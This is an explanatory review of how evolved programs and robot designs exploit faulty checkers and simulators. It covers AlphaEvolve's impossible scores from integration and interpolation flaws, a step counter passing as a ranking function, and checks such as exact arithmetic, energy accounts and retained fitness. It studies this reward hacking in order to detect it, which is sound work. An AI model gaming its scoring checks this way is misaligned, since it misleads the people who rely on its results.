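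Georgiev and colleagues used this approach, which they call search mode, whenever they wanted a good object and didn't need to understand how the program worked. Each program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. It can start from the best object that earlier programs found. They did this mainly because asking a language model for a new program is far more expensive than scoring one object, and a search program can try millions of objects per request. In their experience, asking for a search program gave much better results than asking for the object directly.

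They preferred a constructor when they wanted a general formula. In what they call generalizer mode, the program has to build an object for any size n and is scored on many sizes. This produced a family of sets in three dimensions, with a formula that works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. A list of coordinates for one prime would not have shown how to build the set for the next.

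Symmetry is therefore only part of the case for constructors. Georgiev and colleagues note that many "nice" mathematical objects have short programs, and suggest that searching among programs "might act as a powerful prior for simplicity". They offer this as a possible explanation but report no experiment that isolates it.

#### A search program can produce irregular objects

An evolved program can itself run a search, storing an object as a list of numbers and adjusting them one at a time. The object then effectively has a direct encoding, even though the genome is a program, so most of the bias toward regular objects disappears.

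Many of the results fit this. On a problem about how a function overlaps with itself, search mode improved a lower bound from 0.889 to 0.961 with a highly irregular function made of 50,000 steps. AlphaEvolve also found record packings of 11 and 12 hexagons inside a larger hexagon. Johann Schellhorn, who later refined them, pointed out that AlphaEvolve had not made the final construction completely symmetric.

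The needle problem comes closest to a comparison between the two kinds of program. The task is to slide n thin triangles along a line so that together they cover as little area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve beat a known self-similar arrangement within five to ten evolutionary steps, mostly with irregular arrangements. When Georgiev and colleagues asked for short, readable constructors that worked for any n, the constructors did worse than the known arrangement at large n. They became competitive only after the prompt suggested that arrangement as a starting point. The two experiments also had different instructions and scoring, so the type of program may not explain the whole difference.

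Other good solutions combine a pattern with exceptions. For a problem about sums and differences, AlphaEvolve improved the record with a set containing every whole number from −159 to 111 and 38 scattered ones. In another problem, the aim is to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s whose sums stay small along evenly spaced positions. AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 without help. When told to try sequences that were at least approximately multiplicative, it reached 380 in the same time. In a multiplicative sequence, the value at position n × m is the product of the values at n and m whenever n and m have no common factor. The value at position 6, for example, is the product of those at 2 and 3, so the values at primes and powers of primes determine all the others. This pattern gave the search a better start, but following it exactly excludes the best solutions, because the longest multiplicative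 sequence that meets the requirement has length 344 and the longest of any kind has length 1,160.

#### What later systems evolve

Systems from 2026 use both approaches. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) starts with a program that searches for packings and evolves a better program from it. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) notes that once the checker is correct, the evolved code can be anything from a hard-coded pattern to a randomized search. The same checker could therefore score both encodings, which is necessary for comparing their exploits.

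Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it on 36, and fell short on the other eight. These figures don't separate constructors from search programs.

### High scores from faulty checkers

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited weaknesses in how they had set up a problem. It happened on the first problem they tried. They wanted a function f that makes this ratio as large as possible:

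(smallest value of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx for any t from 0 to 1) / (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve proposed functions directly, and the checker estimated the integrals numerically. Evolution always ended up with a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score by exploiting the integration method.

For example, suppose a checker estimates the area under a function from its height at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If the function is 1 at those 11 points and 0 everywhere else, its estimate is 1, but the true area is 0. A short program can describe this function because the points are evenly spaced, so this kind of flaw can reward regular exploits too.

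The irregular functions in the actual experiment are evidence against the claim that a generative encoding keeps evolution away from irregular exploits. But these functions may still have short descriptions. For example, sin(1000x²) looks erratic on a coarse plot, though its formula is short. Georgiev and colleagues describe the shape of the functions but not the length of the code.

They say that if they tried this problem again, they would allow only step functions with a fixed step width and a limited height. For such a function, with step width δ and heights h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the overlap at a shift of k steps is an ordinary sum:

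δ(h₁h₁₊ₖ + h₂h₂₊ₖ + h₃h₃₊ₖ + …)

Between these shifts, the overlap changes along a straight line, so its smallest value is always at one of them, and the checker no longer has to estimate anything between sample points. This repair works by excluding functions the checker can't measure properly. It also makes the encoding more direct, since the object becomes a list of heights. The same setup improved the bounds on several similar problems, but no new run on this one is reported.

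#### A shortcut between two correct points

In another experiment, the checker scored each network correctly but combined them incorrectly. The problem was to find how few triangles a large network can have if a given share of its possible connections is present. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks. Each gave a point, with its share of connections on one axis and its share of triangles on the other. The checker joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area under them.

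Between certain points, the true minimum curves above the straight line that joins them. A network with half of all possible connections can avoid triangles entirely, while one with two thirds must contain at least 2/9 of all possible triangles. Halfway between these two points, the straight line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the straight lines cut off as much of the curve as possible.

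Georgiev and colleagues noticed the exploit because the total area was smaller than the proven optimum. The exploit was probably very regular. The straight lines save the most area when the points are at the corners of the curve, and these corners come from networks whose nodes are divided into groups of equal size, with each node connected to every node in the other groups and to none in its own.

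The repaired checker relies on a proof that the minimum rises by at most three units of triangle density for each unit of connection density. From each point, it draws a horizontal line to the left and a line with slope 3 to the right, and counts only the area below all these lines. This can overestimate the minimum but never underestimate it. With the new score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct solution. More precise arithmetic would not have fixed the old score.

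#### Exact arithmetic is not always an exact check

Rounding can also create false scores. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, so a checker can miss a small negative value among large terms. For one problem about where a function changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast checker that rounds with a slower one that uses exact fractions. They call the fast one "leaky", but don't report how many false solutions it accepted.

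A checker that tests too few points can accept a wrong solution even if it uses exact fractions. Suppose a polynomial must never be negative, and the checker tests it at every whole number. The polynomial (x − 0.3)(x − 0.7) passes every test, but its value at x = 0.5 is −0.04. The checker would need to examine the roots as well.

A small numerical error is acceptable if a theorem guarantees that an exact solution exists nearby. AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres that can all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The computed overlap between spheres was not exactly zero, but it was small enough for such a theorem to apply. For a problem about spreading points evenly over a sphere, Georgiev and colleagues accepted errors below 10⁻⁸ and left the proof for later, so those results are still candidates.

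Discrete problems are easier to check exactly, because a computer can test every pair or triple of elements. In *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026), only correct constructions received a positive score. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) searches for tables of zeros and ones that satisfy exact constraints.

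#### A counter in place of a measurement

Some false solutions pass even an exact check. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to study a procedure that repairs the sharp points of a geometric shape step by step. The goal is to find a function that measures how much repair remains, so its value should fall as the procedure advances. In the first few runs, the values of some functions fell only because the functions used information that revealed how many steps had taken place, such as the number of new surfaces the procedure had created. If that number rises by one at each step, its negative falls by one, whether or not the shape has improved.

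This is closer to a fitness loophole than to a simulator exploit, because the arithmetic is correct but the score doesn't measure what the mathematicians wanted. A counter is also an extremely short program, so a bias toward simplicity would favour it. It depends on the genome being code that can read its inputs, which a fixed list of coordinates can't do.

Users often have to discover such omissions themselves. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months identifying hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards to steer it toward valid solutions.

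### A comparison that mathematics makes possible

No published study appears to compare how often evolved programs and evolved lists exploit the same checker. As with the physics simulators, the evidence consists of case reports without rates. These reports show that evolved programs can produce some exploits that look irregular and others that are probably very regular.

The function problem would make a good controlled experiment. A researcher could restrict every object to a step function, restore a numerical integration method with known errors, and evolve the heights in three ways: as a list, with a program that prints them, and with a program that searches for them. The exact formula would give every winner's true score. Dividing that score by the one from the faulty checker would give the retained fitness, with no uncertainty about the retest.

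The groups would need the same number of scored objects, rather than the same number of language-model requests, because one request can produce a search program that submits millions of objects to the checker.

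## Tests outside the simulator, and whether regular designs hide exploits

Unlike a mathematical construction, an evolved robot cannot be checked exactly, so an experimenter can only repeat the trial under more accurate conditions and measure how much of the score remains.

### Retained fitness

Retained fitness is a design's fitness in a more accurate test divided by its fitness in the simulator used for evolution. For example, if a hypothetical robot travels 3.8 body lengths in that simulator but only 0.6 when the experimenter repeats the trial with a time step one-tenth as long, its retained fitness is 0.6/3.8, or about 0.16.

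The ratio is meaningful only if the score rises in proportion to what the experimenter cares about. In Clune's walking experiment, fitness was 2 raised to the power of the distance squared. A robot that travels 2 units in simulation and 1.8 in a better test keeps 90 per cent of its distance but only 59 per cent of its fitness, so the ratio should use distances.

A low value also needs a control. Evolution picks the best of many thousands of trials, and some winners were lucky in their starting posture or the order their feet touched the ground. These robots would lose distance in almost any retest. To check for this, the experimenter can repeat the trial in the original simulator with a slightly different starting posture. If the robot in the example still covers 3.6 body lengths, luck is an unlikely explanation for the drop to 0.6. If it covers only 0.7, the gait was already fragile, and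 the time step may have little to do with the loss.

### Three checks and what they miss

#### A finer time step or a second physics engine

A shorter time step exposes accumulated integration errors. In the earlier example of a swinging joint under Euler's method, the energy grew 2.7-fold in one second. With steps a tenth as long, each step adds a hundredth as much energy and there are ten times as many steps, so the energy grows by only about 10 per cent. A creature that depended on this gain would lose most of it.

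Rerunning a simulation with a smaller time step misses errors that don't shrink with the step. In *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots*, Strgar, Matthews and colleagues (2024) simulated robots as small masses connected by springs. On flat ground, a mass stopped dead when it touched the surface, so it couldn't slip. They considered this rule acceptable on flat terrain but "wildly inaccurate" elsewhere, because it let robots cross vertical and upside-down surfaces. They used a different friction rule for rugged ground. A robot that relied on the first rule to climb a wall would climb it at any time step.

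A second physics engine can expose a faulty friction rule if its own rule is different, but a disagreement between two engines doesn't show which is wrong. Howison, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation*, review the simulators available for soft robots and note that each has trade-offs, and that general-purpose engines can be less accurate than models made for a single problem. A gait that doesn't exploit simulator errors may still fail in the second engine because that engine models soft materials badly.

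Stiff parts also make a robot slower to simulate, because they can require shorter time steps. A part of mass m and stiffness k vibrates at the angular frequency √(k/m), and many simple integration methods become unstable if the step is longer than about 2/√(k/m). With these methods, making a part 100 times stiffer at the same mass requires steps ten times shorter. Li, Kong and Kriegman (2025), in *Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots*, point out that animal bone is seven orders of magnitude stiffer than fat, while the "bone" in Cheney and colleagues' soft robots was only one order of magnitude stiffer. Matching the natural ratio at the same mass would require "bone" a million times stiffer and steps a thousand times shorter. Few experimenters would have the computing time to do this for a whole evolutionary run, though they might for the winners.

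#### An energy account

A simulator can also keep accounts of where a robot's energy comes from. Let W be the work done by the motors and D the energy lost to friction and damping. Then:

unexplained energy = (energy at the end − energy at the start) − (W − D)

Suppose the motors do 20 joules of work, and friction and damping remove 14. A robot that started at rest should have gained 6 joules, as movement or height. If it has gained 9, the simulator has added 3 joules by mistake. The program should check this at every step, not only at the end, because energy created at contacts may be offset by a similar loss elsewhere. In the vibrating soft robots, the surplus would have appeared each time the simulator pushed a cell out of the ground.

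The energy account misses errors that don't create energy. A foot that can't slip does no work on the ground, so a robot could climb a wall without the account showing an error. The account also counts energy from an impossibly powerful motor as legitimate. Sims' creatures that moved by hitting themselves exploited an error in momentum, which would need a separate momentum account to detect.

#### Hardware

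Only a physical test removes every simulation error at once, but it can't distinguish a simulator exploit from the ordinary reality gap. A design that exploits a loophole in the fitness function will usually pass the test.

Physical robots take time to build, so experimenters test few of them. Suppose a share x of the winning designs are exploits, and an exploit always fails when built. The chance that n randomly chosen winners all pass is then (1 − x)ⁿ. If 95 per cent of the winners were exploits, a single robot would still pass one time in 20. Ten robots would all pass one time in 20 if the share were 26 per cent.

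Howison and colleagues describe ways to get more from a small number of physical trials. In the transferability approach, experimenters build a few designs, train a model to predict how much performance other designs would lose in hardware, and reward designs with a small predicted loss. A robustness filter, which works entirely in simulation, disturbs the body, the controller or the environment and keeps the designs that still perform. An exploit that needs one exact posture would probably fail this filter, while one that works in many postures would pass.

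### Robots built from evolved designs

Strgar and colleagues list 49 searches for robot bodies, from Sims' in 1994 to their own, and mark 12 as having led to a physical robot. One of the 12, by Lipson and Pollack in 2000, used a direct encoding and explored up to 100,000 designs in a run. Another, by Hornby and colleagues in 2003, used an L-system to generate chains with up to 349 joints, each moving in its own rhythm without sensor input. Hiller and Lipson's soft robot of 2012 is also among them. The list doesn't give the number of copies or variants made, or compare the robots' performance with the simulation. It is therefore evidence that both kinds of encoding can produce buildable robots, but it can't tell us whether either avoids exploits.

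HyperNEAT gaits have also run on a real four-legged robot. In 2011, Jason Yosinski and colleagues evolved them on the robot itself, which rules out simulator exploits but leaves no simulated score to compare with the physical one. In 2013, Suchan Lee and colleagues evolved the gaits in simulation first, which is necessary to measure how much fitness they retain on a real robot.

#### A direct encoding with a count of unstable robots

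Strgar and colleagues used a direct encoding for their own robots. One set of binary genes determined which triangles of a lattice the body filled, and another determined which springs acted as motors. After each change to a body, the program trained a new neural controller for it in 35 steps. A run lasted 1,000 generations and tested about 10 million robots.

The simulation occasionally became unstable, so Strgar and colleagues discarded robots whose scores became infinite or undefined, or changed sharply from one training step to the next. They had found that sharp changes indicated unstable body mechanics, which could produce large artificial distances. On average, these rules removed 0.20 per cent of the robots in a run, or about 20,000 out of 10 million.

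This published rate comes from a confirmed direct encoding, and the collections of anecdotes have no equivalent. It isn't an exploit rate, though, because it counts all robots tested, not just winners, and some of those removed probably had poor scores. Milder errors could also have raised a robot's score without causing a sharp change. The figure would be more useful with a matching one for a generative encoding in the same simulator.

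To get a design they could build, Strgar and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with a smaller lattice and at most two motors. They filtered the results for designs that would be easy to manufacture and built one from printed parts and metal alloy springs that change length when heated. The robot had two parallel copies of the flat simulated body.

| Version | Movement over five cycles |
|---|---|
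| Simulated design | 0.6 body lengths forward |
| Built robot | 0.8 body lengths forward |
| Built robot with one motor replaced by a passive spring | None |
| The same reduced robot with 9 grams added at the front | 0.4 body lengths backward |

The retained fitness is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, so the simulator had underestimated the design. Removing a motor also showed that the forward movement depended on the evolved arrangement, not just on shaking an object of that shape.

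The test was more lenient than the ratio suggests. The simulated robot used feedback from its sensors, but the experimenters switched the real springs on and off themselves to imitate the simulated pattern, so they tested only the robot's body and not its controller. They also measured distance per cycle. The heated springs moved much more slowly than the simulated ones, so comparing speeds would give a far lower ratio. This hardware could not have reproduced an exploit that relied on rapid twitching.

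#### Robot legs under both encodings

Collins, Cottier and Howard (2019), in *Comparing Direct and Indirect Representations for Environment-Specific Robot Component Design*, used both encodings to evolve the lower leg of a six-legged robot on a grid of 16 × 32 × 16 voxels. The direct genome described each leg as five to ten curved strands, with separate numbers for the path and thickness of each strand. The generative genome was a CPPN. They ran each encoding ten times in each of three simulated materials, with 50 generations per run and 20 legs per generation.

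A leg scored well if the motors needed little torque to move it through one step and if it used little material. The CPPN legs did significantly better in all three materials.

| Material | Fitness, direct | Fitness, CPPN |
|---|---|---|
| Soil | 11.06 | 29.06 |
| Gravel | 0.124 | 0.140 |
| Fluid | 0.075 | 0.148 |

All of these scores come from simulation. Collins and colleagues designed the legs for 3D printing and for mounting on existing robots, but left testing how well they transfer to hardware for future work. Neither experiment compares how much fitness different encodings retain outside the simulator, because Collins and colleagues tested their two encodings only in simulation and Strgar and colleagues have a physical score for only one encoding.

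Retesting the legs could well change their ranking. The simulated gravel consisted of 380 particles, each a centimetre wide, and the simulated fluid of 316 larger ones. A narrow leg might meet less resistance passing between such particles than it would in real water. Repeating the simulation with smaller particles would be a simple first check, much like using a finer time step.

The best legs for soil may also have exploited a loophole in the fitness function. They were thin rods, which disturb very little soil and so need little torque. The function did not measure how well a leg pushed the robot forward or whether it could carry the robot's weight. A real rod would need little torque too, so it might also score well in a physical test of the same kind, even if it made a poor leg.

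#### Which designs get built

Researchers rarely choose at random which winning designs to build. Strgar and colleagues built a design with two motors, though the robots in their main experiments had up to 453 springs, any of which could be a motor. Collins and colleagues found that CPPNs often produced legs in disconnected pieces, so in the main comparison they kept the largest piece and stretched it to the required length. These choices make sense for someone who wants a working robot, but they also affect which exploits can appear in the hardware.

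Suppose a laboratory builds only designs that are connected, sturdy and easy to print, and therefore rejects half of the directly encoded winners but few of the CPPN winners. The directly encoded robots it builds may contain fewer exploits than the directly encoded winners as a whole, because a body made of tiny, fast-moving parts is hard to print. A fair comparison would take a random sample of winners that reached the same fitness under each encoding. The experimenters would retest all of them with a finer time step, build as many as possible, and report the ones they couldn't build.

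### Whether a natural appearance is evidence

People often describe designs from CPPNs as natural. Collins and colleagues call Cheney and colleagues' soft robots life-like, and they compare one of their own gravel legs to a human foot and ankle. People could mistake this natural appearance for evidence that a design works without exploiting the simulator.

How much a natural appearance counts as evidence depends on how often exploits look natural too. As an example with invented figures, suppose 20 per cent of winners are exploits under either encoding, and people judge the winners' appearance as follows.

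| | Direct | CPPN |
|---|---|---|
| Honest designs that look natural | 60% | 95% |
| Exploits that look natural | 10% | 90% |
| Exploits among all natural-looking winners | 4% | 19% |

If a directly encoded design looks natural, the chance that it uses an exploit falls from 20 to 4 per cent. For a CPPN design, the chance falls only to 19 per cent, because nearly all CPPN designs look natural. A smooth and symmetric shape is therefore weak evidence about why a CPPN design won, though it is stronger evidence when the encoding is direct.

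The invented percentages make the strongest possible case that regular designs hide exploits. In practice, some exploits would look strange under any encoding, such as a creature that leaps to an impossible height. A design's appearance can also be useful if it suggests a test. For example, Collins and colleagues explain that the wide foot of the gravel legs spreads the load and keeps the leg from sinking. Someone could test this by narrowing the foot and measuring whether the leg sinks and needs more torque, first in the simulator and then in real gravel.

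### Two networks that draw the same skull

A regular appearance can also hide an irregular mechanism. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using images from PicBreeder, a website where people bred pictures encoded by CPPNs.

They started with the evolved CPPN that produces an almost symmetric picture of a skull, and rearranged it into layers without changing what it computes. Then they trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the colour of every pixel. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the error. The two networks produce skulls that look the same.

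Each internal node in a CPPN also produces one value per pixel, so Kumar and colleagues could draw each node's output as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and the network contained only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the patterns were an asymmetric patchwork with many fine details unrelated to the skull, and left-right symmetry appeared only in the final layer.

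Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, some weights had a clear effect, such as changing the height of the mouth or making the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture with no recognisable pattern.

The trained network's organisation is called a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, here drawing the left and right halves, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity comes from a single mechanism and unrelated features have separate controls.

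#### What the skulls imply for exploits

Both skulls come from CPPNs, so the experiment doesn't compare direct and generative encodings. It shows that a generative encoding allows a network to reuse information but doesn't guarantee reuse, since a CPPN can produce two matching halves with two separate mechanisms.

Two controllers that respond identically to every possible sensor reading will have the same retained fitness in every test, whatever their internal structure. But evolution only tests the readings that occur in the training simulator. Suppose a four-legged robot has a separate mechanism for each leg, and all four respond alike to the forces that occur in simulation. On real ground the forces are different, and one leg may respond differently from the others even though the gait was symmetric in the simulator.

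*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point in more general terms. Two networks can be indistinguishable on the data they were tested on and still react differently when someone intervenes in the process. *Learning the identity* (2026) gives the mathematical reason. If a network first computes g₁ and then applies g₂ to the result, one can insert any reversible function h after the first stage and undo it before the second:

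g₂(g₁(x)) = (g₂ ∘ h⁻¹)((h ∘ g₁)(x))

The output is the same for every h, but the internal values can be completely different, so an inspector who sees only the output can't tell which internal version produced it.

#### How much the search process matters

The order of discovery may explain the evolved skull's tidy structure. Symmetry appeared in its ancestry between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything resembled a skull, and later pictures inherited it. PicBreeder's users also had no fixed target and selected pictures that interested them.

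Robots, by contrast, usually evolve under a fitness function that rewards the same thing throughout. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used NEAT to evolve CPPNs toward PicBreeder images as explicit targets. The resulting networks had more nodes and connections than the originals, which hints at fractured structure. If that holds for robots, a CPPN evolved to maximise distance may resemble the trained skull network more than the bred one, and the robot's symmetric body would be a poor guide to the network's internal structure.

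#### Objections and later experiments

One objection is that examining individual nodes could miss a tidy description of the skull that is spread over many nodes and visible only after a mathematical transformation. Kumar and colleagues consider this unlikely, because they still found disorder when they examined the trained network's main directions of variation instead of its nodes, and when they changed its weights in random combinations. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) gives the objection some support from another kind of network. In its experiments, a reversible transformation revealed separate parts for the content and style of images. The method failed when the labels were shuffled, so the transformation had not created the separation by itself.

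Others have questioned whether SGD is to blame. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a PicBreeder network, replaced its other weights with random ones and trained it again. Many of the internal patterns were now symmetric, though less clearly organised than in the original. They got a similar result by training a dense network and repeatedly removing nodes that duplicated others, which reduced it from 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not produce this structure. The best number of layers differed for each picture.

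*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced PicBreeder's human users with AI models that choose among images. Changing the weights of one resulting network, which drew a skull, mostly produced other skulls, so it was less fractured than Kumar and colleagues' trained network. But no weight controlled a feature as specific as the mouth or an eye. The comparison is uncertain because the two networks drew different skulls, and because the trained network had a fixed structure while the other grew under NEAT.

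Two of the original authors have since helped to show that training can produce more regular networks directly. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train a second network to compress the internal patterns of the first, and reward the first for making those patterns easy to compress. On a PicBreeder butterfly, this gave a nearly identical picture with much more regular internal patterns. Open-ended search may therefore not be the only way to get a unified network.

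These results weaken the claim that SGD generally produces fractured networks. But in each case, networks with similar outputs had very different internal structures, which is the narrower point that matters for exploits.

### Whether reuse makes a fault easier to find

The opposing argument is that a design built from copies should be easier to inspect. If one node of a graph genome describes all four legs, an inspector has one leg circuit to understand instead of four. If that circuit makes the legs twitch at a frequency where the simulator wrongly adds energy, a single change removes the exploit from all four. A directly encoded robot might exploit the same error with four slightly different circuits, so the inspector would have to study each one and might repair three and miss the fourth.

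Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a simple function that illustrates the difference. A network can compute the absolute value of x by adding max(0, x) and max(0, −x). In a unified version, one weight k multiplies the sum:

k × [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)]

In a fractured version, each half has its own weight:

a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x)

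If all three weights are 1, the outputs are identical. Raising k to 1.1 makes both halves steeper, but raising a to 1.1 changes only the right half. Changing a weight thus reveals a difference that isn't visible in the original outputs.

Lehman and Stanley applied the same idea to learning. They repeatedly trained networks on one part of a pattern, first toward a variation and then back to the original, and measured the damage to the untrained part. Networks with a unified structure preserved that part substantially better, if the variation was compatible with the structure. An experimenter could adapt this test to a walking robot by adjusting the controller for the left legs only and checking whether the right legs change in the same way. If they do, the legs probably share a mechanism, and a fault in one leg is likely to appear in the others.

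The argument for easier inspection is strongest for graph genomes and L-systems, where the genome specifies which parts are copies, as a CPPN does not. An inspector could find the weight that controls the mouth in the CPPN evolved to produce a skull, but the CPPN trained to produce one had no weight with a clear meaning.

Reuse also helps more with explaining a fault than with noticing it. An inspector who accepts the first of four identical legs will probably accept the other three. If the inspector has a 30 per cent chance of recognising that one leg's movement is physically impossible, seeing all four will therefore probably raise that chance to less than the 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴) that four independent looks would give. If only one leg moves impossibly, the inspector can at least see that it differs from the others.

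An inspector who compares parts with each other will therefore tend to miss exploits that every part shares. An energy account checks each joint against the laws of physics instead, so it would flag all four twitching legs. The inspector could then find the one node that describes the legs, remove the twitch and measure how much of the distance the design still covers.
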